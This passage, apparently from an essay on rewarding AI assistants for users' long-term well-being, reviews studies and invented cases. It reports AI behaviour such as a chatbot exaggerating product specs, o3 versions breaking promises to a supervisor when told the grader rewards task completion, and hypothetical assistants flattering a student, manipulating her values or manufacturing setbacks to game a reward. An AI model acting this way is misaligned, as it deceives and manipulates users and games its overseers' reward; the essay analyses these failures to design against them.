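The immediate ratings were almost the same, although one chatbot left people worse off on average than if they had bought nothing. An immediate rating depends on what the customer expects, and a chatbot can raise those expectations by exaggerating. In one example, a chatbot trained on immediate ratings claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when none did. In the hindsight version, the simulation produces the outcome without using what the chatbot said, so even if the simulation is inaccurate, the chatbot can't improve the outcome by misleading the customer.

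Ratings based on outcomes also depend on luck. Good advice can turn out badly, as a sound investment does in Hersch and Weltman's example, and a rater who sees only one outcome may blame the adviser. Averaging over many simulated outcomes reduces this problem. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) also uses hindsight to reassess the earlier steps of a response.

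Liang and colleagues define the user's utility as a discounted sum of later rewards, so their results concern long-term consequences and not the order of events or the relations between them. With the same procedure, a rater could see a whole simulated year and judge it on any grounds, including whether an early sacrifice had led to a later benefit. But checking a television's resolution is much easier than simulating what would have happened to Don's marriage without counselling. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their simple form of simulation may not be enough for long processes with many stages.

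### Errors of memory become part of the reward

A rater who judges a long history has to remember it, and *PREFAB* (2026) notes that the peak-end rule strongly influences labels that people give afterwards. A reward model could learn this effect from choices like those in the cold-water experiment, where 22 of 32 students chose the longer and more painful trial. To predict those choices, the model has to score the longer trial about 0.79 higher. Both trials begin with the same 60 seconds, so a model that sums rewards over time has to give the extra 30 seconds of painful water a reward of 0.79. At that rate, an hour of it would be worth about 95, and a system trained with this reward would try to keep people's hands in the water.

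A history-dependent model can avoid this absurd result by crediting the gentler ending instead. But it would still reproduce the students' error, and more comparisons of the same kind would only make it more confident. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) makes a similar argument about biases caused by a rater's condition at the time. These biases push choices in a consistent direction, so they don't average out like random mistakes. If a bias raises the chance of choosing one of two equally good responses from 50% to 53%, the reward model learns a reward difference of 0.12 between them, and training can then produce more and more of whatever feature the raters favoured.

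Learning algorithms can add a bias of their own. *Trace-Mediated Peak Bias* (2026) finds that peaks have an exaggerated influence in some deep reinforcement learning systems, and argues that preventing this requires an adaptive method of updating the network.

Comparisons alone can't show whether a preference for a good ending is a value or an error. A designer could also collect moment-by-moment ratings and ask people to explain any overall verdict that departs from them. But a written record may not be enough to prevent errors, since people also misjudged others' discomfort from written ratings.

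### Long histories take a long time to judge

In Christiano and colleagues' experiments, contractors took three to five seconds to make a typical comparison, so 700 comparisons took less than an hour. At 250 words a minute, a conversation of 750,000 words would take about 50 hours to read, so one comparison between two such conversations would take about 100 hours.

In *Beyond a Million Tokens* (2025), two people rated the quality of conversations too long to read in full, so they were told to read the first 25 turns. That may be enough to check whether a conversation is realistic, but someone who reads only the beginning can't know whether the assistant kept a promise or whether a bad start led to something good.

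Language models can read long histories much faster than people can, but they don't always judge them the same way. In Chen and colleagues' tests, the models of early 2025 agreed with people on about 60% of judgements of single turns and on a markedly smaller share of judgements of whole conversations. Today's models may do better, but checking them still requires people to judge some long histories. Giving raters a summary saves them time, but whoever writes it has to decide which events matter, just as the designer of a reward machine does.

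### A good reward may not become the model's goal

Even if a reward captured people's judgements perfectly, training might teach a model to seek high scores rather than what the scores measure. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied this in versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of reinforcement learning, without safety training. They trained two copies of each version on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the automatic grader rewards finishing tasks and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other, the grader rewards honesty and the leadership prefers finishing tasks.

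Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise they had made to a supervisor. The table shows how often they broke it.

| Version of o3 | Told that the grader rewards finishing | Told that the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

By the later stage, whether the model kept its promise depended mainly on what it believed the grader wanted. Højmark and colleagues suspect that the documents made honesty more prominent in general. That would lower the rates in both columns, so the difference between the copies is better evidence than either rate alone. The figures come from unreleased versions without safety training, so they don't show how often a finished product breaks promises.

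The reward machine for promises can't prevent this. One model might keep its promises because it made them, and another because it expects a penalty of 5 for breaking them. As long as the grader notices every broken promise, both models behave the same way and get the same reward, so training doesn't favour the first. Their behaviour differs when the second model thinks nobody is checking, for example when a promise falls due weeks later in a separate conversation. A designer can use the same kind of test to look for this difference, by giving two copies of the assistant opposite beliefs about whether the grader checks promises and seeing whether both keep them.

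## An assistant that acts on the shape of a user's life

Assistants with memory can now help the same person for years. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a system that builds a summary of each ChatGPT user from past chats and revises it over time. For example, a note that someone is going to Singapore in July later becomes a note that they went. Users can read and correct the summary, and say which topics ChatGPT should bring up.

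OpenAI checks whether the memory carries useful facts into later chats, follows the user's preferences and stays current. All three tests concern the quality of the next answer, and a summary kept for that purpose might leave out a degree the user abandoned eight years ago. Anyone judging the shape of the user's life would need to know about that degree.

Personal agents also act between conversations. OpenAI's agents, called Dots, take on continuing responsibilities and look for ways to help before the user asks. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives examples such as watching for suitable apartments and looking for new customers as the user's business grows. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) presents a similar agent as a way to help people meet their goals. Those goals can be long-term, such as a yearlong exercise plan (ABC News, *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse,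 emphasizes safety and privacy*, 2026). Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, expects such agents to work around the clock on people's relationships, health and careers.

### What developers aim for and what studies find

OpenAI says in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it cares less about how long people use ChatGPT than about whether they leave having done what they came for. It also tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. When someone asks whether to break up with their boyfriend, OpenAI wants ChatGPT to help them think it through without giving an answer, an approach the company calls "guiding—not deciding". Meta says that Muse reflects on what matters to each person. None of these product descriptions specifies a reward.

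A user's return to an assistant doesn't necessarily mean that it benefits them, because people can want more of something that they enjoy less and that does them no good. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, found signs of this in a trial with 2,028 British adults, who talked to a language model every weekday for four weeks. Some had a version that acted warm and sought a relationship with them, and others had a colder one. In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth the gap was 4 points. People's sadness at the end of conversations grew over the trial, and it grew faster with the warm versions. The conversations had no discernible benefit for their psychological or social health.

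Other studies are also discouraging, although most are short. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial with 2,302 people in Britain. Of those who spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, 75% later reported following its advice, but their well-being did not improve. Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice* adds that the follow-up came two weeks later, and that 60% followed the advice even on severe, high-stakes personal problems.

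In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people asked a model for relationship advice on five consecutive days. They felt closer to it each day, whether or not it remembered them. Afterwards, people whose model either had no personal information or remembered earlier chats were less comfortable asking other people for advice than before. Those whose model drew on a questionnaire they had filled in beforehand showed no such drop in comfort with asking friends and experts. Everyone talked to a model, so the study can't show what would have happened without one.

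The longest study, *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. At the second survey, those who used the chatbots more intensively spent less time with other people, which was in turn associated with lower well-being. This indirect link was small, with well-being about 0.02 standard deviations lower for each additional standard deviation of use. The second survey measured all three at once, so low well-being may have led people to withdraw and use chatbots more.

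*AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports better results for a tool designed for well-being, tested in a semester-long randomised trial with students. Loneliness fell in both groups but faster among those who used the tool, and resilience rose only among them. The tool mainly improved positive feelings, with little sign that it reduced negative ones.

These studies measure how well people are doing at one or more times, but not whether a good period made up for a bad one or whether a later success made earlier effort worthwhile.

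### A mode for long-term well-being

Anderson and colleagues want companies to offer at least one opt-in mode that they train and evaluate for long-term well-being. Users would also choose the assistant's role. A concierge carries out requests, a collaborator thinks problems through with the user, and a coach challenges the user. The assistant would briefly explain any disagreement, and the user could overrule it.

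Anderson and colleagues give the example of a user who keeps asking for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" may be a reasonable answer each time, but weeks of such answers can delay an honest look at the relationship. They suggest three training signals that could detect the problem. The one that takes the fewest resources scores each reply for features that psychologists link to well-being, such as helping the user tolerate uncertainty. The second takes more resources and trains a model to predict how a conversation will turn out. The third takes the most, and it compares whole trajectories and favors those that end with less regret or greater clarity.

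Comparing whole trajectories could account for the order of events and how one led to another, although Anderson and colleagues propose it mainly to capture delayed consequences. But an assistant can also reduce regret by persuading the user that they lost nothing. A designer has to choose whose judgement of the past to trust to decide whether that counts as success.

Critics may object that tracking users for months is unreliable and invades their privacy. Anderson and colleagues agree that the measurements should be optional and minimal, but reply that companies already optimise for engagement, which can affect people's lives in the long run without anyone checking how.

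### Which self judges the life?

People's values change, and an assistant can help to change them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) adds this to the standard model of reinforcement learning. At each step the person has a cognitive state θ, which covers their preferences, beliefs and emotions. The assistant's action can affect the person's next cognitive state as well as the outside world. Because the same step can have a different reward under each θ, the designer has to decide which θ to use to evaluate it.

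In their main example, a system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob now values each exposure at −100, but he would value it at 100 if he became a conspiracy theorist. Suppose doing nothing is worth 0. If we score each step by Bob's values at the time, three exposures are worth −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so the system should convert him. If we score every step by his final values, even one exposure is worth 100. If we score every step by his initial values, three exposures are worth −300, so the system should leave him alone.

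The initial self is not always a better judge. If Bob starts as a conspiracy theorist, an assistant with the same objective keeps him one and tries to win him back if he loses interest. In an example adapted from Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although it wouldn't make him happy. An assistant that serves this ambition turns him into a poet and encourages him to continue even though he now dislikes his life.

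Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives.

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each step | Rewards making the person easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Rewards winning over the final self by any means |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Holds people to values they may outgrow |
| Natural shifts | The selves the person would have become without the assistant | Gives up on helping people improve beyond that, and can still reward influence |
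| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, provided the assistant doesn't alter how they develop | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person now, looking one step ahead | Ignores later costs, as with clickbait |
| Privileged reward | One set of values that the designer considers correct | The designer has to choose the values |
| ParetoUD | Every self the person could become | Often permits only inaction |

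Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, ParetoUD, allows a policy only if every possible self thinks it at least as good as doing nothing. Among the allowed policies, it picks one that can't be improved for one self without making it worse for another. Bob's present self objects to any exposure, so the system must do nothing. For an assistant that has already spent years with someone, it may be hard to say what "doing nothing" would mean.

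Additivists face this problem too, because seven of the eight objectives add up evaluations of single steps and still disagree about Bob. Adding θ to the state doesn't help, because a memory of what Bob used to value doesn't show whether his old values or his new ones should count. Carroll and colleagues also point out that a different story about the same numbers can change people's judgement, which is similar to Velleman's claim of strong irreducibility about lives. If the influence were therapy that Bob dreaded and later valued, for example, many people would trust the later Bob.

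An assistant has more incentive to influence a user over a long relationship. Suppose changing a user's values brings an initial loss of 50 points of satisfaction and a gain of 0.1 points a day afterwards. The gains take 500 days to make up for the loss, so an assistant with a one-month horizon has no reason to attempt the change, but one with a three-year horizon does. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for real-time reward when a person's values can change only once, permanently. A short horizon is not a complete solution, because it can reward clickbait whose harms appear later.

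### One student and four rewards

Suppose Leila left a nursing degree at 20 after failing her exams. At 28 she enrols again for four terms and uses an assistant that remembers their conversations and can act for her. The table gives her average session rating, out of 10, for each term in four possible histories, and each history's score under four designs. The numbers are invented.

| What happens | Ratings | Sum of ratings | Bonus for improvement | Learned judge | Stated goals |
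|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant is honest, and Leila finishes | 5, 6, 7, 8 | 26 | 32 | 32 | 0 |
| The assistant flatters her, and she fails her final exams | 8, 8, 8, 3 | 27 | 17 | 27 | −10 |
| The assistant falsely discourages her at first, and she finishes | 2, 6, 7, 8 | 23 | 35 | 33 | −10 |
| The assistant is honest, and she leaves for an apprenticeship she prefers | 5, 5, 8, 8 | 26 | 32 | 26 | 0 |

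The bonus for improvement adds twice the difference between Leila's last and first ratings to the sum. The learned judge is a reward model that reads the whole history. It has learned to add 6 to the sum when someone finishes what they once abandoned, and 4 when they overcome a setback on the way. Under the last design, Leila has asked for honest feedback and for help finishing the degree unless she cancels that goal. Failing to honor either request subtracts 10.

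### Adding up session ratings

An atomist such as Feldman could justify this design if each rating measured how well Leila was doing at the time. But the ratings cover only her sessions, and they measure her opinion of the assistant more directly than how her life is going.

Flattery wins by 27 to 26. If the period were one term longer, honesty would win by 34 to 30, provided Leila's rating stayed at 3 if she failed her exams or at 8 if she passed. But a longer period also gives the assistant more time to change what satisfies her. Carroll and colleagues describe an assistant that soothes Alice's worries about her health, because she is easier to satisfy when she stops trying to eat well. Leila's assistant could similarly persuade her that qualifications don't matter, and she might then sincerely give it high ratings.

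Summing session ratings also rewards the assistant for being needed more often. Sixty sessions rated 6 add up to 360, while thirty rated 9 add up to 270. A designer could use the average instead, but a difficult session before an exam would lower it, so the assistant would score higher by avoiding that session.

Even a month of ratings can mislead a designer. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people rated the warm versions 7.4 points more engaging on average, which adds up to 148 points over 20 sessions. Yet the conversations had no measurable benefit for people's health. People didn't rate the warm versions as more helpful, so the result depends on which question the designer asks.

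### Rewarding improvement

Kamm's and Glasgow's arguments could justify a bonus for improvement. With the table's weight of 2, the assistant scores highest by discouraging Leila at the start, a manufactured setback equivalent to moving to Underwhelming Town. As with Glasgow's formula, a weight below 1 prevents this. At 0.25, honesty scores higher, 26.75 to 24.5.

It is harder to keep the weight small when the assistant collects ratings every day, just as it was for Glasgow when a moment lasted a day. If Leila's daily rating rises steadily from 4 to 8 over 700 days, the weight has to be 52.5 for the improvement to add just 5% to the sum, and spoiling her first day would then raise the total. The assistant could do that without appearing to sabotage her, by starting with an unusually hard placement test and a gloomy comment on the result.

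The designer can prevent this by measuring the starting level before the assistant is involved. The remaining bonus then depends only on the final level, as in Fletcher's formula, which gives the assistant a reason to save good things for the end. Suppose the assistant finds that Leila is owed a refund, which would raise her well-being by 4 in whichever term she receives it. If the last term has an extra weight of 0.25, the refund counts as 5 in that term. The assistant would delay it even if waiting reduced its benefit to 3.3, because 3.3 × 1.25 is still more than 4.

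Someone who accepts the formula has to say the delay is good for Leila. But Leila could agree that a life should end well and still object that nobody told her about the money.

### A learned judge of the whole story

Velleman and Kauppinen could justify this design, because it can take account of how events are connected. The first and last histories in the table have the same sum and two ends, so neither of the first two designs can tell them apart. A judge that reads the whole history can see that Leila finished in one and not in the other. It could also find out whether she later used something she learned from her failure at 20.

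But the judge in the table has learned to overvalue comebacks. It adds 4 for overcoming a setback that made Leila's life worse by 3, so false discouragement scores 33 and honesty scores 32. Portmore's limit on the value of redemption would prevent this, but a designer can't easily impose that limit on a neural network whose output doesn't show how much of the score comes from redemption.

A preference for comebacks can also pressure people to continue with a failing project. Suppose that in her third term Leila has a 40% chance of passing, and an employer offers her an apprenticeship. The judge scores finishing the degree at 100, staying and failing at 10, and the apprenticeship at 40. Staying is then worth 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 10 = 46, which is more than the apprenticeship, so by these scores the assistant should encourage her to stay. But if 30 of the 100 points are for the comeback and Leila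 doesn't care about comebacks, staying is worth only 34 to her and she should leave. An assistant that encouraged her to stay by reminding her how far she has come would be giving her bad advice, though she would probably experience it as support.

The designer might solve this by letting Leila judge her own story at the end. This replaces the sum in the final-reward objective with a judgement of the whole, but it has the same weakness. The assistant could convince her that dropping out made her resilient even if it didn't, in which case Kauppinen would say that she was mistaken about her life. If the judge reads a summary that the assistant wrote, the assistant doesn't have to convince Leila.

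Leila may not want her life treated as a story. Perhaps she enrolled because she finds anatomy interesting, and thinks of her first attempt as something that happened to a much younger person. An assistant that treats each exam as a step towards redemption makes her old failure the theme of her studies. Strawson's point that some people don't experience their lives as stories matters in practice here, even if it doesn't refute Kauppinen. Kauppinen advises people not to make decisions by thinking about their life stories, so a narrativist could agree that the assistant should not bring up Leila's.

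### Goals that the user states

The last design uses reward machines to track what Leila has asked for and penalises breaches. Ross's duty of fidelity could justify it if the assistant has accepted her requests. The design doesn't need a theory of what makes a life good. Both honest histories score 0, so the assistant has no incentive to influence whether she becomes a nurse or an apprentice.

The danger is that Leila's earlier self controls her later one, as with initial reward. Carroll and colleagues imagine that Alice tells her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food, and later asks it to ignore this and order some. If the assistant follows her latest request, the earlier one was pointless, but if it refuses, she can never change her mind. One solution is for the assistant to ask users how they can cancel a goal when they set it. Leila could say that she may change her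 study timetable at any time, but that the assistant should wait a week before helping her withdraw from the degree. She could still withdraw by herself in the meantime.

As with promises, the designer needs a separate reward for useful work, and using session ratings for it would bring back some of the pressure to flatter. Cancelled goals carry no penalty, so the assistant may gain by encouraging Leila to drop the difficult ones. The table also assumes that the system can recognise flattery. If it can't, the flattering history scores 0, like the honest ones.

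Finally, the assistant could meet the goal in a way that defeats its purpose. ABC News quotes Meta as saying that Muse "advances the work on its own" once someone shares a goal. That is helpful for booking a holiday. But if the assistant wrote Leila's essays, she might get the degree and hardly deserve it, so her success would have little narrative value on Kauppinen's formula. She would also be a worse nurse. So a list of goals has to record which parts the user wants to do herself.

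### When it is unclear whether shape matters

A designer unsure which view is right could average them. With 60% confidence in additivism and 40% in a final weight of 0.25, the average weight is 0.1. The assistant would then hold back Leila's refund only if the delay reduced its benefit by less than about 9%, compared with 20% at a weight of 0.25. Averaging reduces the distortion but doesn't remove it. It also assumes that a point means the same thing in both theories, and it can't easily include Velleman, who gives no numbers.

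Alternatively, the assistant could act without asking only where the plausible views agree. This applies the idea behind ParetoUD to theories instead of selves. Nearly all of these views favour telling Leila the truth about her work over discouraging her to improve the slope of her life. They disagree about when she should receive the refund, so the assistant should tell her about it and let her choose. Asking takes little effort, and it also works if the right answer depends on what she cares about.

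Wrongly ignoring order is also a less serious mistake than wrongly acting on it, because Leila can still put her hardest module first or save a holiday for the end of the course. If the assistant acts on order when it doesn't matter, she may lose money or encouragement without ever knowing that they were available. Students in Frederick and Loewenstein's study put almost no price on the order of their tasks, which suggests that ignoring order alone would usually do little harm. The connections between events may matter more, but an assistant is also more likely to misjudge them.

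### Should the user decide the arc?

Leila knows things that the assistant may not, such as why she left at 20 and whether she still minds. She can also settle some questions by deciding, such as whether the degree is still her goal. And the assistant has less reason to manipulate the shape of her life if its reward doesn't depend on that shape. These are strong reasons to leave the choice to her.

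But an assistant can't avoid influencing Leila. Most people in Luettgau and colleagues' trial followed the advice they received, and if an assistant never raises long-term concerns, whatever its training already rewards has more influence. Carroll and colleagues argue that ignoring people's changing preferences doesn't solve the problem. Leila's present self may also be tired, frightened or flattered, and her later self can't object in advance. Alice asked for help because she didn't trust her future decisions.

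Anderson and colleagues answer the charge of paternalism by pointing out that the user controls the mode. They admit that defaults, labels and interface design can still steer people, and want someone to audit these too. They also suggest that the assistant look for worrying patterns over time, such as growing distress or dependence, and start by naming the pattern and asking what the user wants. This seems a better way to respond to the shape of a user's life than saying nothing or scoring it. If Leila wants to withdraw in her third term, the assistant can point out that she left at the same stage last time, ask whether her reasons are different now, and help her compare the degree with the apprenticeship. Its reward should depend on whether what it told her was accurate and useful, and should be the same whether she stays or leaves.
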